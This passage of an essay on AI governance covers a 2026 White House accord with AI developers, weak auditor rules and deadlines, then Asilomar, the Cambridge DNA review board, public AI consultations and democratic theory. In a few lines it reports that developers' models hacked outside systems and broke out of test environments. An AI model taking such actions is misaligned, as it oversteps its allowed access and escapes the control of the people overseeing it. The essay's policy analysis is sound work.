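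Those involved described the same page differently. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Vice President J.D. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

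The brief mention of future laws let Sacks treat the accord as a substitute for legislation and Amodei treat it as a first draft of a law, so neither had to give up anything he had argued for in public. Two months later, Amodei outlined a law that included outside audits.

Trump's phrase also shows how little there was to enforce the promises. A moral obligation can influence a company if breaking it would be embarrassing, which requires outsiders to find out. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Nothing in the accord would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

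### Who may audit

The accord does not define an independent auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, pointed out that it leaves open who may do the work, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and a reader who saw only a favourable conclusion would not know about these flaws.

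Desai has an interest in the answer, because Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor with a similar interest, argues that proper rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals. But financial auditing has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned more in 2000 from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to supervise auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI auditors have no comparable regulator, and the signatories choose and pay their own auditors.

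### The deadlines of December

In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). Another vice-chair was Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. When it began work, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

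Its leaders met representatives of the six companies on Thursday 3 December. Semafor, a news site, first reported that they had agreed on deadlines, citing a Trump administration official. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of deadlines for "four central goals" of a "nonbinding accord". Later that evening the White House posted the commitments on one of its X accounts. The government confirmed the story within hours, so the official probably did not leak it against the administration's wishes. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do.

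| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety-monitoring team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies do not have to publish the audit results. The deadline covers only hiring the auditor, and there is no date for finishing the audits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. In it, the companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to have minimum standards, but they only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. That meeting is the one step that would review whether a company had kept its other commitments.

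The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined these areas. It also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. At the end of 2024, the forum's members included Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and xAI, which signed it, were not members. Using the forum may make meetings easier to arrange, but it puts another private organisation between the public and the talks.

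The dates still improve on the original text. On 1 January anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced its plan. The company will also either have hired an auditor or not, although outsiders may have to take its word for it. California's SB 53 helps somewhat by requiring large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators on each new model.

Precise promises are also easier to enforce through the law against deception. The Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson leads, would struggle to prove that a company had lied about taking safety seriously, but could much more easily prove that it had lied about hiring an auditor. The threat is still limited, because a company that missed the deadline and admitted it would not have deceived anyone.

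### The government's own testers

If companies choose their own auditors and keep the findings, government testers could provide an independent check. The main civilian testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which made the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

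On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The White House has a stake in the test results. It presented the accord as proof that the industry can police itself, and a damaging result for a signatory's model would undermine that claim. It also has favourites and opponents among the developers, as Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon showed. An official who reports to the president's staff may hesitate to criticise one company's model, or feel pressure to be harsher on another's.

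The report does not establish that anyone changed a test result. The centre was never independent in the way a court is, because the president appoints the commerce secretary and can dismiss them. An administration dealing with models that break into other organisations' computers has good reasons to want quick information from its own experts, but it could get this through a published order stating who receives the results and who may alter them. The informal arrangement left no such text, and outsiders learned about it only because people spoke to a reporter.

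### The Paris Call

France led another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web, which linked the text to President Emmanuel Macron, reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Outsiders could see what each signatory had promised, but would find it hard to show that one had broken the testing promise, since it could always reply that a test had not been appropriate. Involving several governments therefore did not produce firmer wording than the White House had obtained alone.

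### Private drafting and vague wording

The best argument for drafting such promises in private is that people who disagreed about regulation signed the same accord. Earlier in September, Mark Zuckerberg had argued that each company should ensure its own safety, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had rejected new laws, and Amodei had called for common standards. If the drafting had been public, each would have faced more criticism for accepting less than he had called for. In private, they agreed on a text within 17 days of Amodei's essay, though some of the groundwork dated from the summer.

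It matters whether this agreement was specific or vague, because vague wording can get signatures even when the two sides' limits don't overlap. Suppose a company would accept at most 20 days of government testing before a release, and the government needs at least 30. No number satisfies both, and talking privately won't change that. But both can sign a promise of "adequate testing", because each expects to interpret it in its own way. Private talks help when the limits do overlap and public vows would stop the two sides from reaching a deal.

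The accord seems to reflect agreement on some points and disagreement on others. Nine weeks later, all six companies accepted dates for auditors and board reviews, which suggests they had some real agreement on those steps. They did not agree on whether the government should regulate frontier models, but the line about possible future laws let them sign anyway.

Private drafting can be precise. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York and the sponsors of the RAISE Act negotiated in private and settled on exact fines and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic and the Pentagon spent weeks arguing over individual phrases. In both cases a regulator, a court or a military customer would later have to apply the words. No institution has the job of applying the accord to a disputed case, so the companies had little reason to make it precise, and the White House could announce a success whether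 or not they did.

Negotiators working behind closed doors could still have adopted all three changes that Wang and colleagues recommended for voluntary pledges. They could have defined independence, required a public summary of each audit, and given Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, different duties from OpenAI. The 2025 study, which was available to them, had identified the lack of public verification as the main flaw in the previous pledge. The accord also lacked public verification, which suggests that the signatories either did not consider this a flaw or preferred to leave it in place.

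Negotiating in private did exclude people who might have objected before the signing. Desai published her criticism within six weeks of the accord, and an auditor shown a draft would probably have asked the same questions. The White House could have bargained in private and still released the text for two weeks of comments, as the European chairs did with each draft of their code. The European case also shows that drafters can hear objections and do little about them. The same happened here after *Fortune* published the criticism. The December deadlines required the companies to hire independent auditors within four weeks but still did not define "independent."

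## Public deliberation in practice, from gene splicing to citizens' panels on AI

Members of the public had no part in drafting the White House promises of 2023 or 2026. One possible reason for leaving them out is that they may not understand the technology well enough to help. An early test of that assumption came in the 1970s, after biologists learned to join genes from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Scientists wrote safety rules among themselves, and then a group of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent four months deciding whether the rules were good enough.

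### The Asilomar conference

By 1973 biologists could insert a foreign gene into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and splicing DNA from animal viruses into DNA that could copy itself. The committee could not enforce this moratorium. It also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

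*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes, archives and interviews. Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, because soon afterwards he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, while it turned the conference's conclusions into detailed rules.

Berg chose the participants, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. Almost all were leading molecular biologists. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, complained that very few had experience with dangerous germs. The meeting was therefore short of relevant experts as well as lay people.

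Sixteen journalists attended on the condition that they would file nothing until the conference ended. They could record the sessions to help them write their stories, but they could not broadcast the tapes. The delay let scientists change their minds without having it reported the next morning, and the public still got an independent account within days. The Federal Reserve later adopted a similar but much longer delay for its transcripts.

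On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and it wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The organisers also kept some large subjects off the agenda, including biological weapons and commercial profit, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). A recent treaty seemed to have dealt with biological weapons, but the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were secretly seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb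 thinks that if the patent effort had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

The participants agreed on detailed safety rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes a scheme in which scientists would estimate the risk of an experiment and match it to one of four levels of containment. At the lowest level, they had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. Scientists were to hold off on a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes. The rules were meant to be strictest at the start and to change as researchers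 learned more.

On the evening before the last day, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which made the scientists keener to show that they could settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote the final statement overnight and put it to a vote just before lunch the next day. Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had helped start the debate, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement.

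An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Unlike the White House accord of 2026, the scientists' agreement then had an institution that could interpret the rules and withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

### Model or warning?

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves and keep the public's trust. Hurlbut (2025) calls this reputation "near-mythic" in *Taking responsibility*, and historians disagree about whether Asilomar deserves it.

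Charles Weiner objected that the participants discussed the safety of their tools, "the means, not the ends", and left out questions such as whether anyone should alter human genes (GMWatch (2025)). Susan Wright goes further in an email that Biosafety Now published, describing the conference as a political event designed to support the NIH's earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls. She says the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because discussing them could have upset the plan. GMWatch and Biosafety Now both campaign for tighter control of biotechnology, but Weiner and Wright each spent years studying this history.

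Defenders reply that a broader meeting would have agreed on nothing. One of the few non-scientists at Asilomar makes this argument in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 gives it some support. The organisers invited 300 people from six continents, including activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous communities, to discuss topics from bioweapons to ownership of genetic resources. The meeting produced 27 separate statements instead of a joint agreement, and each statement needed the backing of only a tenth of those attending.

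A narrow agenda probably made agreement easier in 1975, but it did not settle the public argument. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and lawsuits after the conference. Sheldon Krimsky, another historian of the controversy, suggested that Berg could have asked health and environmental organisations to nominate participants, though he admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the discussion. Krimsky had a stake in this question too, because he served on the citizens' board in Cambridge.

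Fredrickson also warns against judging the conference by what happened later. Nobody in 1975 knew that the feared epidemics would never come, so their absence does not show that the scientists were right to decide alone. Asilomar is a good precedent for writing technical rules quickly under uncertainty, but a poor one for getting other people to accept them. Within 16 months, the scientists had to defend those rules to a city council.

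### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard planned to refit a laboratory for work at P3, the second-highest containment level under the new NIH guidelines. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the Cambridge city council held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July.

The first hearing opened with high-school students singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, scientists answered in probabilities, which reassured few people (Cambridge Day (2026)). The hearings were much closer to the shallow public debate Simone Chambers feared than to careful deliberation.

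They did lead to a decision, though. The council voted five to four to ask for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium for another three months. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the risks while the work was on hold.

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs. He expected a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral members to spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. He also expected it to be hard to fill a board with geneticists who had not already made up their minds. He therefore appointed residents who did no biological research. They included a structural engineer, a nun, a former mayor, a public-health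 nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, so some of them knew a good deal about health.

The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, and could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. But it could only advise the city's health commissioner, and Sullivan limited it to the question of whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The ethics of altering life were outside its task, as they had been at Asilomar.

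In December 1976 the members agreed unanimously that the research should continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the guidelines and conditions law. Every P3 experiment had to use a bacterial strain that the NIH had certified as weakened. Laboratories had to train their staff, check whether the bacteria were resistant to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had colonised workers' intestines. Each university safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the university, and a new city committee could inspect laboratories. The city banned experiments too dangerous for P3, and it could fine violators $200 a day or close the laboratory.

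The ordinance also covered more research than the national rules. The NIH could set conditions only on federally funded research, but the city's law applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in Cambridge, including any that a private company might run.

The council passed the ordinance by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977, after defeating Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit saying he still opposed the research. Councillor Barbara Ackerman doubted that the city could stop scientists, since they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

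This is good evidence that lay people can deliberate about a technical subject if they have enough time and help. The members took most of their extra conditions from other groups' reports, but they had to understand the proposals well enough to choose between them. Two Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, praised the members' work in The Harvard Crimson. Wald's praise counts for more, because he had opposed the research and lost.

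It is still a single case. Nobody surveyed the members before they started, so there is no measure of how far their views moved. According to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had both more polished arguments and better data, and an outsider cannot tell how much each influenced the members.

Admirers also credit the board with the city's later success. Cambridge Day reports that eight other cities and two states passed similar laws, and that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Michael John Gorman, who directs the MIT Museum, writes that the residents gave the city "both safety and the most innovative square mile on the planet" (MIT STS Program, *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer*, 2026). The historian Luis Campos makes a milder version of this claim in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. Clear rules may well have reassured companies,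 but Harvard and MIT would have attracted them anyway, so we can safely conclude only that local regulation did not drive the industry away.

### Asking the public about AI

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have run several public consultations. None of the sponsors in the table had a legal duty to act on what people told them.

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the question | Subject |
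|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | The two organisers | Rules for a chatbot |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta, with Stanford | How chatbots should advise people and how human they should seem |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 residents chosen by lot | The Belgian government | AI in the European Union |
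| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 residents | The digital ministry | Online fraud and false content |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI | How its models should behave |
| Stanford and several companies, 2025 | About 500 people in India and the United States | The companies, with Stanford | AI agents |

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, helped Anthropic test what would happen if the public wrote the list. The invitation, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on other people's rules or add their own, and they proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

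The organisers used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. A rule scored well only if every group tended to support it. With two groups, the score is roughly the share of supporters in one multiplied by the share in the other. Suppose one group has 800 participants and the other has 200. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one support a rule, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A rule that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49, although fewer participants support it overall.

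This scoring protects a minority from rules it strongly dislikes. It also removes the subjects on which the public is most divided, and leaves the company to decide those.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic found that about half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The company did not release the experimental model, but in 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this project.

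The experiment showed that a developer can turn public preferences into a working model. It provided much less evidence about deliberation, because Polis does not let participants reply to each other. Participants also voted only once on each statement, so nobody can tell whether taking part changed their minds.

OpenAI has run similar projects. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on "alignment assemblies", the group's name for exercises that gather public views on AI (Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). In 2025 it asked people to judge possible answers from a model and compared their choices with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It found broad agreement, accepted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements, and rejected or postponed others. OpenAI published its reasons, but it alone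 decided which objections were good.

The forums that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran for Meta came closer to real deliberation. Participants read briefing papers, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They answered the same questionnaire before and after, so the researchers could measure changes of opinion. In 2023, participants became more positive about AI after the discussions. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it.

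Those conclusions suit Meta, which wants to build such chatbots. They may still be sincere, and people who have just spent hours learning about a product may have good reasons to fear it less. But Meta chose the subject. Participants discussed how a chatbot should talk, and nobody asked them how long Meta should test a model or whether it should release open models.

Stanford's 2025 forum involved several companies, including Microsoft, and dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk jobs but wanted stronger safeguards for medical and financial decisions. This topic is closer to safety commitments, though it concerns how people use a finished product rather than how a developer trains or tests it.

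Governments have asked citizens' panels broader questions. Belgium held its panel over three weekends in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The residents heard from experts and wrote a joint report on what Europe should do about AI. But negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act the previous December, and the European Parliament approved it in March, before the panel had finished. The report came too late to change the law, though it could still influence how officials applied it or what they did next.

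Taiwan's exercise had a clearer result. Scammers were using AI-generated videos of famous people in online advertisements. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to represent the population. The volunteers spent a day discussing the problem online in small groups. Most wanted platforms to verify who paid for advertisements and to share responsibility for victims' losses. A few months later the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. The government already wanted to act against scams, so the panel probably did not cause the law. But it gave ministers timely evidence that the public would support strict rules.

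### Legitimacy without power

The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 about "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make its decisions look fair but gives them no control. Company-run AI panels can be accused of this because the company pays for the exercise, sets the question and decides what to do with the answer. It can present a result it likes as public agreement, or describe the exercise as an experiment if it doesn't like the result.

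The organisers present their work as experimental. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the 2023 project as a pilot of one method among several, and argues that public input is crucial because AI will affect how people work and communicate. Huang and colleagues start from the view that developers should not be the only ones deciding how models behave. On this argument, somebody has to show that public input can work before anyone will give it authority, and a company can start doing that without waiting for a law.

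That was a good answer in 2023, when nobody had tried to train a model this way. It gets weaker each time a company runs another consultation without promising anything in advance. A sponsor could keep the final decision and still commit to publishing a response to every recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for those it rejects. Critics could then see which recommendations it had ignored.

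The Cambridge board was also only advisory, so a lack of formal power doesn't fully explain why these panels have had so little effect. But the council it advised could pass a binding law, and the universities had paused their riskiest experiments until the council decided, so they had a reason to want the board to succeed. An AI developer can ignore a panel and carry on as before.

None of the AI panels described here took part in a negotiation over safety commitments. The closest was probably the People's Panel on AI, which the British campaign group Connected by Data organised in November 2023. Eleven members of the public, chosen by lot, attended events held around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and wrote recommendations. They did not take part in the summit itself, where governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before release.

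Time is a practical obstacle to including such a panel. Cambridge could wait four months for its board because the experiments had stopped. The companies that signed the White House accord had not agreed to stop work during the talks.

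## Democratic arguments for and against public deliberation on powerful technologies

A developer that stops work while a citizens' panel deliberates loses time and money, and its customers may wait longer for something useful. Political philosophers disagree about whether the public's claim to a say is strong enough to justify the delay. Some of their arguments are about fairness, and would hold even if public deliberation did not improve the rules. Others rest on predictions about how deliberation changes the rules, so evidence can count against them.

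### The people at risk

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, defended a very broad right to take part in decisions in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs:

1. People have a right to a say in decisions that could seriously harm them.
2. A frontier developer's decisions about testing and release could seriously harm people outside the company, including people in other countries.
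3. Most of those people have no say in the decisions at present.
4. Developers and governments therefore owe them one.

Robert Nozick had attacked the first premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men want to marry the same woman, her choice will deeply affect all of them, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Goodin's defenders can answer that the rejected suitors are only disappointed, since they never had a claim on her, whereas people do have a claim that others not risk their lives without asking them. This narrower principle would still give a say to people endangered by a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not to a rival company that would only lose sales.

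Goodin also argued that nobody can list the voters before a decision, because whom it affects depends on which option the deciders choose. He concluded that the list must include everyone whom any available option might affect. For a model that could escape its developer's control, that is nearly everyone alive. No institution can consult them all, and the argument doesn't establish whether something less than a vote would be enough, such as a representative, a right to comment or compensation afterwards.

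In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give the public a veto, because even a safe superintelligence would have to wait if people did not want it. But the signatories did not specify how strong public support must be or which public they meant, and a majority of Americans would leave out most of the people at risk.

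In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which leaves open whether society should also have a say in whether anyone builds it.

### Whether diverse groups judge better

Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that including more people improves decisions as well as making them fairer.

1. No single person or profession understands every side of a hard public problem.
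2. People who think differently make different mistakes, and can correct one another.
3. Including more people brings in more ways of thinking.
4. Large, inclusive groups therefore tend to decide better than small groups of the ablest people.

Part of the support for public deliberation comes from an arithmetic result that the social scientist Scott Page popularized. When a group averages its members' guesses, the squared error of that average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses, which measures how much the guesses differ. Suppose a safety test needs 6 weeks, and three people guess 3, 4 and 8. Their average guess is 5, so the group's squared error is 1. Their individual squared errors are 9, 4 and 4, which average 5.67. Subtracting the variance of 4.67 gives the group's squared error of 1.

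The same arithmetic shows a flaw in the third premise, since new members help only if they bring some relevant knowledge along with their different outlook. If a fourth person who knows nothing about testing joins and guesses 20, the variance rises from 4.67 to 45.69, but the average individual squared error rises more, from 5.67 to 53.25. The group's squared error therefore rises from 1 to 7.56.

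Landemore argues that in politics nobody can tell beforehand whose knowledge will be relevant, so it is safer to include everyone or to choose people by lot. This is a poor reason to involve the public in deciding how long a test should run, but a better reason to involve them in deciding which harms it should look for. Asilomar, for example, had too few people who had handled dangerous germs. The argument seems to justify adding lay people and outside specialists to a technical group, but it doesn't justify asking a crowd to estimate technical quantities.

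### Power that answers to nobody

A third argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, its main modern defender, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

1. It is wrong for some people to hold great power over others without having to answer to them, even if they use it well.
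2. The heads of frontier developers hold such power, because they can expose everyone else to serious risks.
3. Public deliberation that leads to binding rules would make them answerable.
4. There should therefore be such deliberation, however well the companies behave.

In his reply to Amodei, Dave Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own regulation, "even if we grant the good intentions of its leaders." He expects commercial pressure to distort those intentions in predictable ways, and notes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

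Karpf's best example is the pay of embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside the staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at the company. One who earns as much as the staff will probably depend on money from Anthropic's investors. Karpf would rather have the government enforce the rules, and he agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

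Karpf is right about who should have the final decision. But until a government acts, company heads set the pace, since continuing at full speed is also a choice. His argument therefore gives Amodei no reason to keep going while waiting for a law.

A more serious challenge to the third premise is that taking power from companies usually means giving it to a government, which can also dominate people. The Pentagon threatened to bar Anthropic from defence work for refusing contract terms, and then did so. Pettit replies that a government does not dominate its citizens if they share control of it and can contest what it does, for instance in court. On that view, moving a decision from a boardroom to a private meeting at the White House does very little to reduce domination.

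### Whether public acceptance makes rules last

The last argument in favour is a prediction about durability.

1. Officials and companies find it harder to abandon a rule if many people would object.
2. People object more strongly to losing a rule if they helped to make it or accepted the reasons for it.
3. Rules that the public has accepted therefore last longer.

The first premise applies the idea of an audience cost to a whole population. The evidence for the second is thin. Tom Tyler found in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that Chicago residents were more willing to obey the law when they thought the authorities treated people fairly. But obeying a law is different from defending it, and Tyler studied individuals rather than companies. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 is a better example, since the city's biotechnology companies still need permits almost 50 years later.

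Sweden's nuclear phase-out shows that a commitment can fail even after the public has accepted it. In a 1980 referendum, voters backed a gradual end to nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline. But energy needs and opinions changed, and in 2010, with most of the reactors still running, parliament voted to allow new ones to replace them.

A defender could reply that the Swedish policy still lasted 30 years, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI, which needed only his signature, lasted less than 15 months. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and it is sometimes better for a policy to change. The scientists at Asilomar wanted strict rules at first so that they could relax them later, and a safety test that was popular with the public in 2026 might be useless by 2028.

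### Public ignorance

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury and argues that a defendant should not have to accept the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence or didn't understand it.

1. People have a right to competent decisions on matters that could seriously harm them.
2. Most citizens know little about politics, and less about how developers train and test AI.
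3. Decisions about frontier AI should therefore not depend on the general public.

The second premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Most people have no reason to study AI testing, because one vote almost never changes an election. A member of a small panel does have a reason, and the residents on the Cambridge review board learned enough in four months to choose sensibly between technical proposals. Brennan's jury comparison supports such panels, since courts educate jurors instead of replacing them with lawyers.

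The first premise also applies to companies. Developers whose models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers cannot assume they are competent. They know much more than the public about how a model works, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much risk other people should bear.

Brennan is willing to consider epistocracy, in which people who know more have more political power. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Donahue examines the extreme case of government by AI and concludes that the usual objections to epistocracy may not apply to it. He still rejects AI rule because it would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally worthwhile together. This is a good reason to let citizens decide what kind of society they want, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a model is likely to escape, since a people could reasonably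 give up some collective achievement to avoid a disaster.

### Speed and the cost of delay

Even a competent panel might finish too late.

1. A rule helps only if it arrives before the technology has outgrown it.
2. Frontier AI can change greatly in a few weeks, while public deliberation takes months.
3. Public deliberation therefore produces rules that are already out of date.

Amodei proposes to change the second premise by slowing the technology down, which would give society more time to deliberate. But even the longest wait in his proposed law, 90 days, is shorter than the Cambridge board's four months. Besides time, deliberation requires someone to gather the participants, give them a question and promise to consider their answer.

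A more practical reply is that some parts of a rule need updating less often than others. The right test for a model may change every few months, but the questions of who may audit a developer and who can order it to stop do not depend on the latest model. The public could settle those questions and leave the list of tests to an agency that can update it.

Opponents also object to what people would lose in the meantime.

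1. Advanced AI will bring great benefits, including cures for diseases.
2. Waiting for public deliberation delays those benefits, or lets a less careful rival take the lead.
3. This loss is greater than the gain from better rules.
4. Developers should therefore not have to wait.

Amodei takes the first premise seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Meta is more concerned about rivals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) reports the company's claim that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead.

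A rough calculation shows what the third premise requires. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. If the danger is that AI kills all 8.2 billion or so people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it loses as long as it lowers that danger by more than 20 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.24 percentage points. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk above 10%, so on his estimate the delay would need to remove at most about a fortieth of it.

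Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% would get the opposite answer, because no delay could reduce it by 0.24 percentage points. So would someone who thinks a careless rival would build the same system on the same date anyway. The calculation also ignores future generations and every benefit except longer lives. Experts can inform the public about these estimates, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a likely cure for today's patients against a small chance of everyone dying, which is a reason to ask the public.

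The second premise is weaker than it looks, because deliberation and development can overlap. Cambridge paused only the riskiest experiments while its board met. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Meta rejects reviews before release but has proposed a way to review models without delaying them, which is to give the government partly trained models, along with technical staff, while training continues.

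### Organised interests

Another argument against open forums is that public deliberation is valuable but open forums may not provide it. This argument draws on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

1. Taking part in a public forum costs time and money.
2. A few companies with a lot at stake will pay that cost, and millions of people with a little at stake will not.
3. Open forums therefore favour organised interests, and make the result look like the will of the public.

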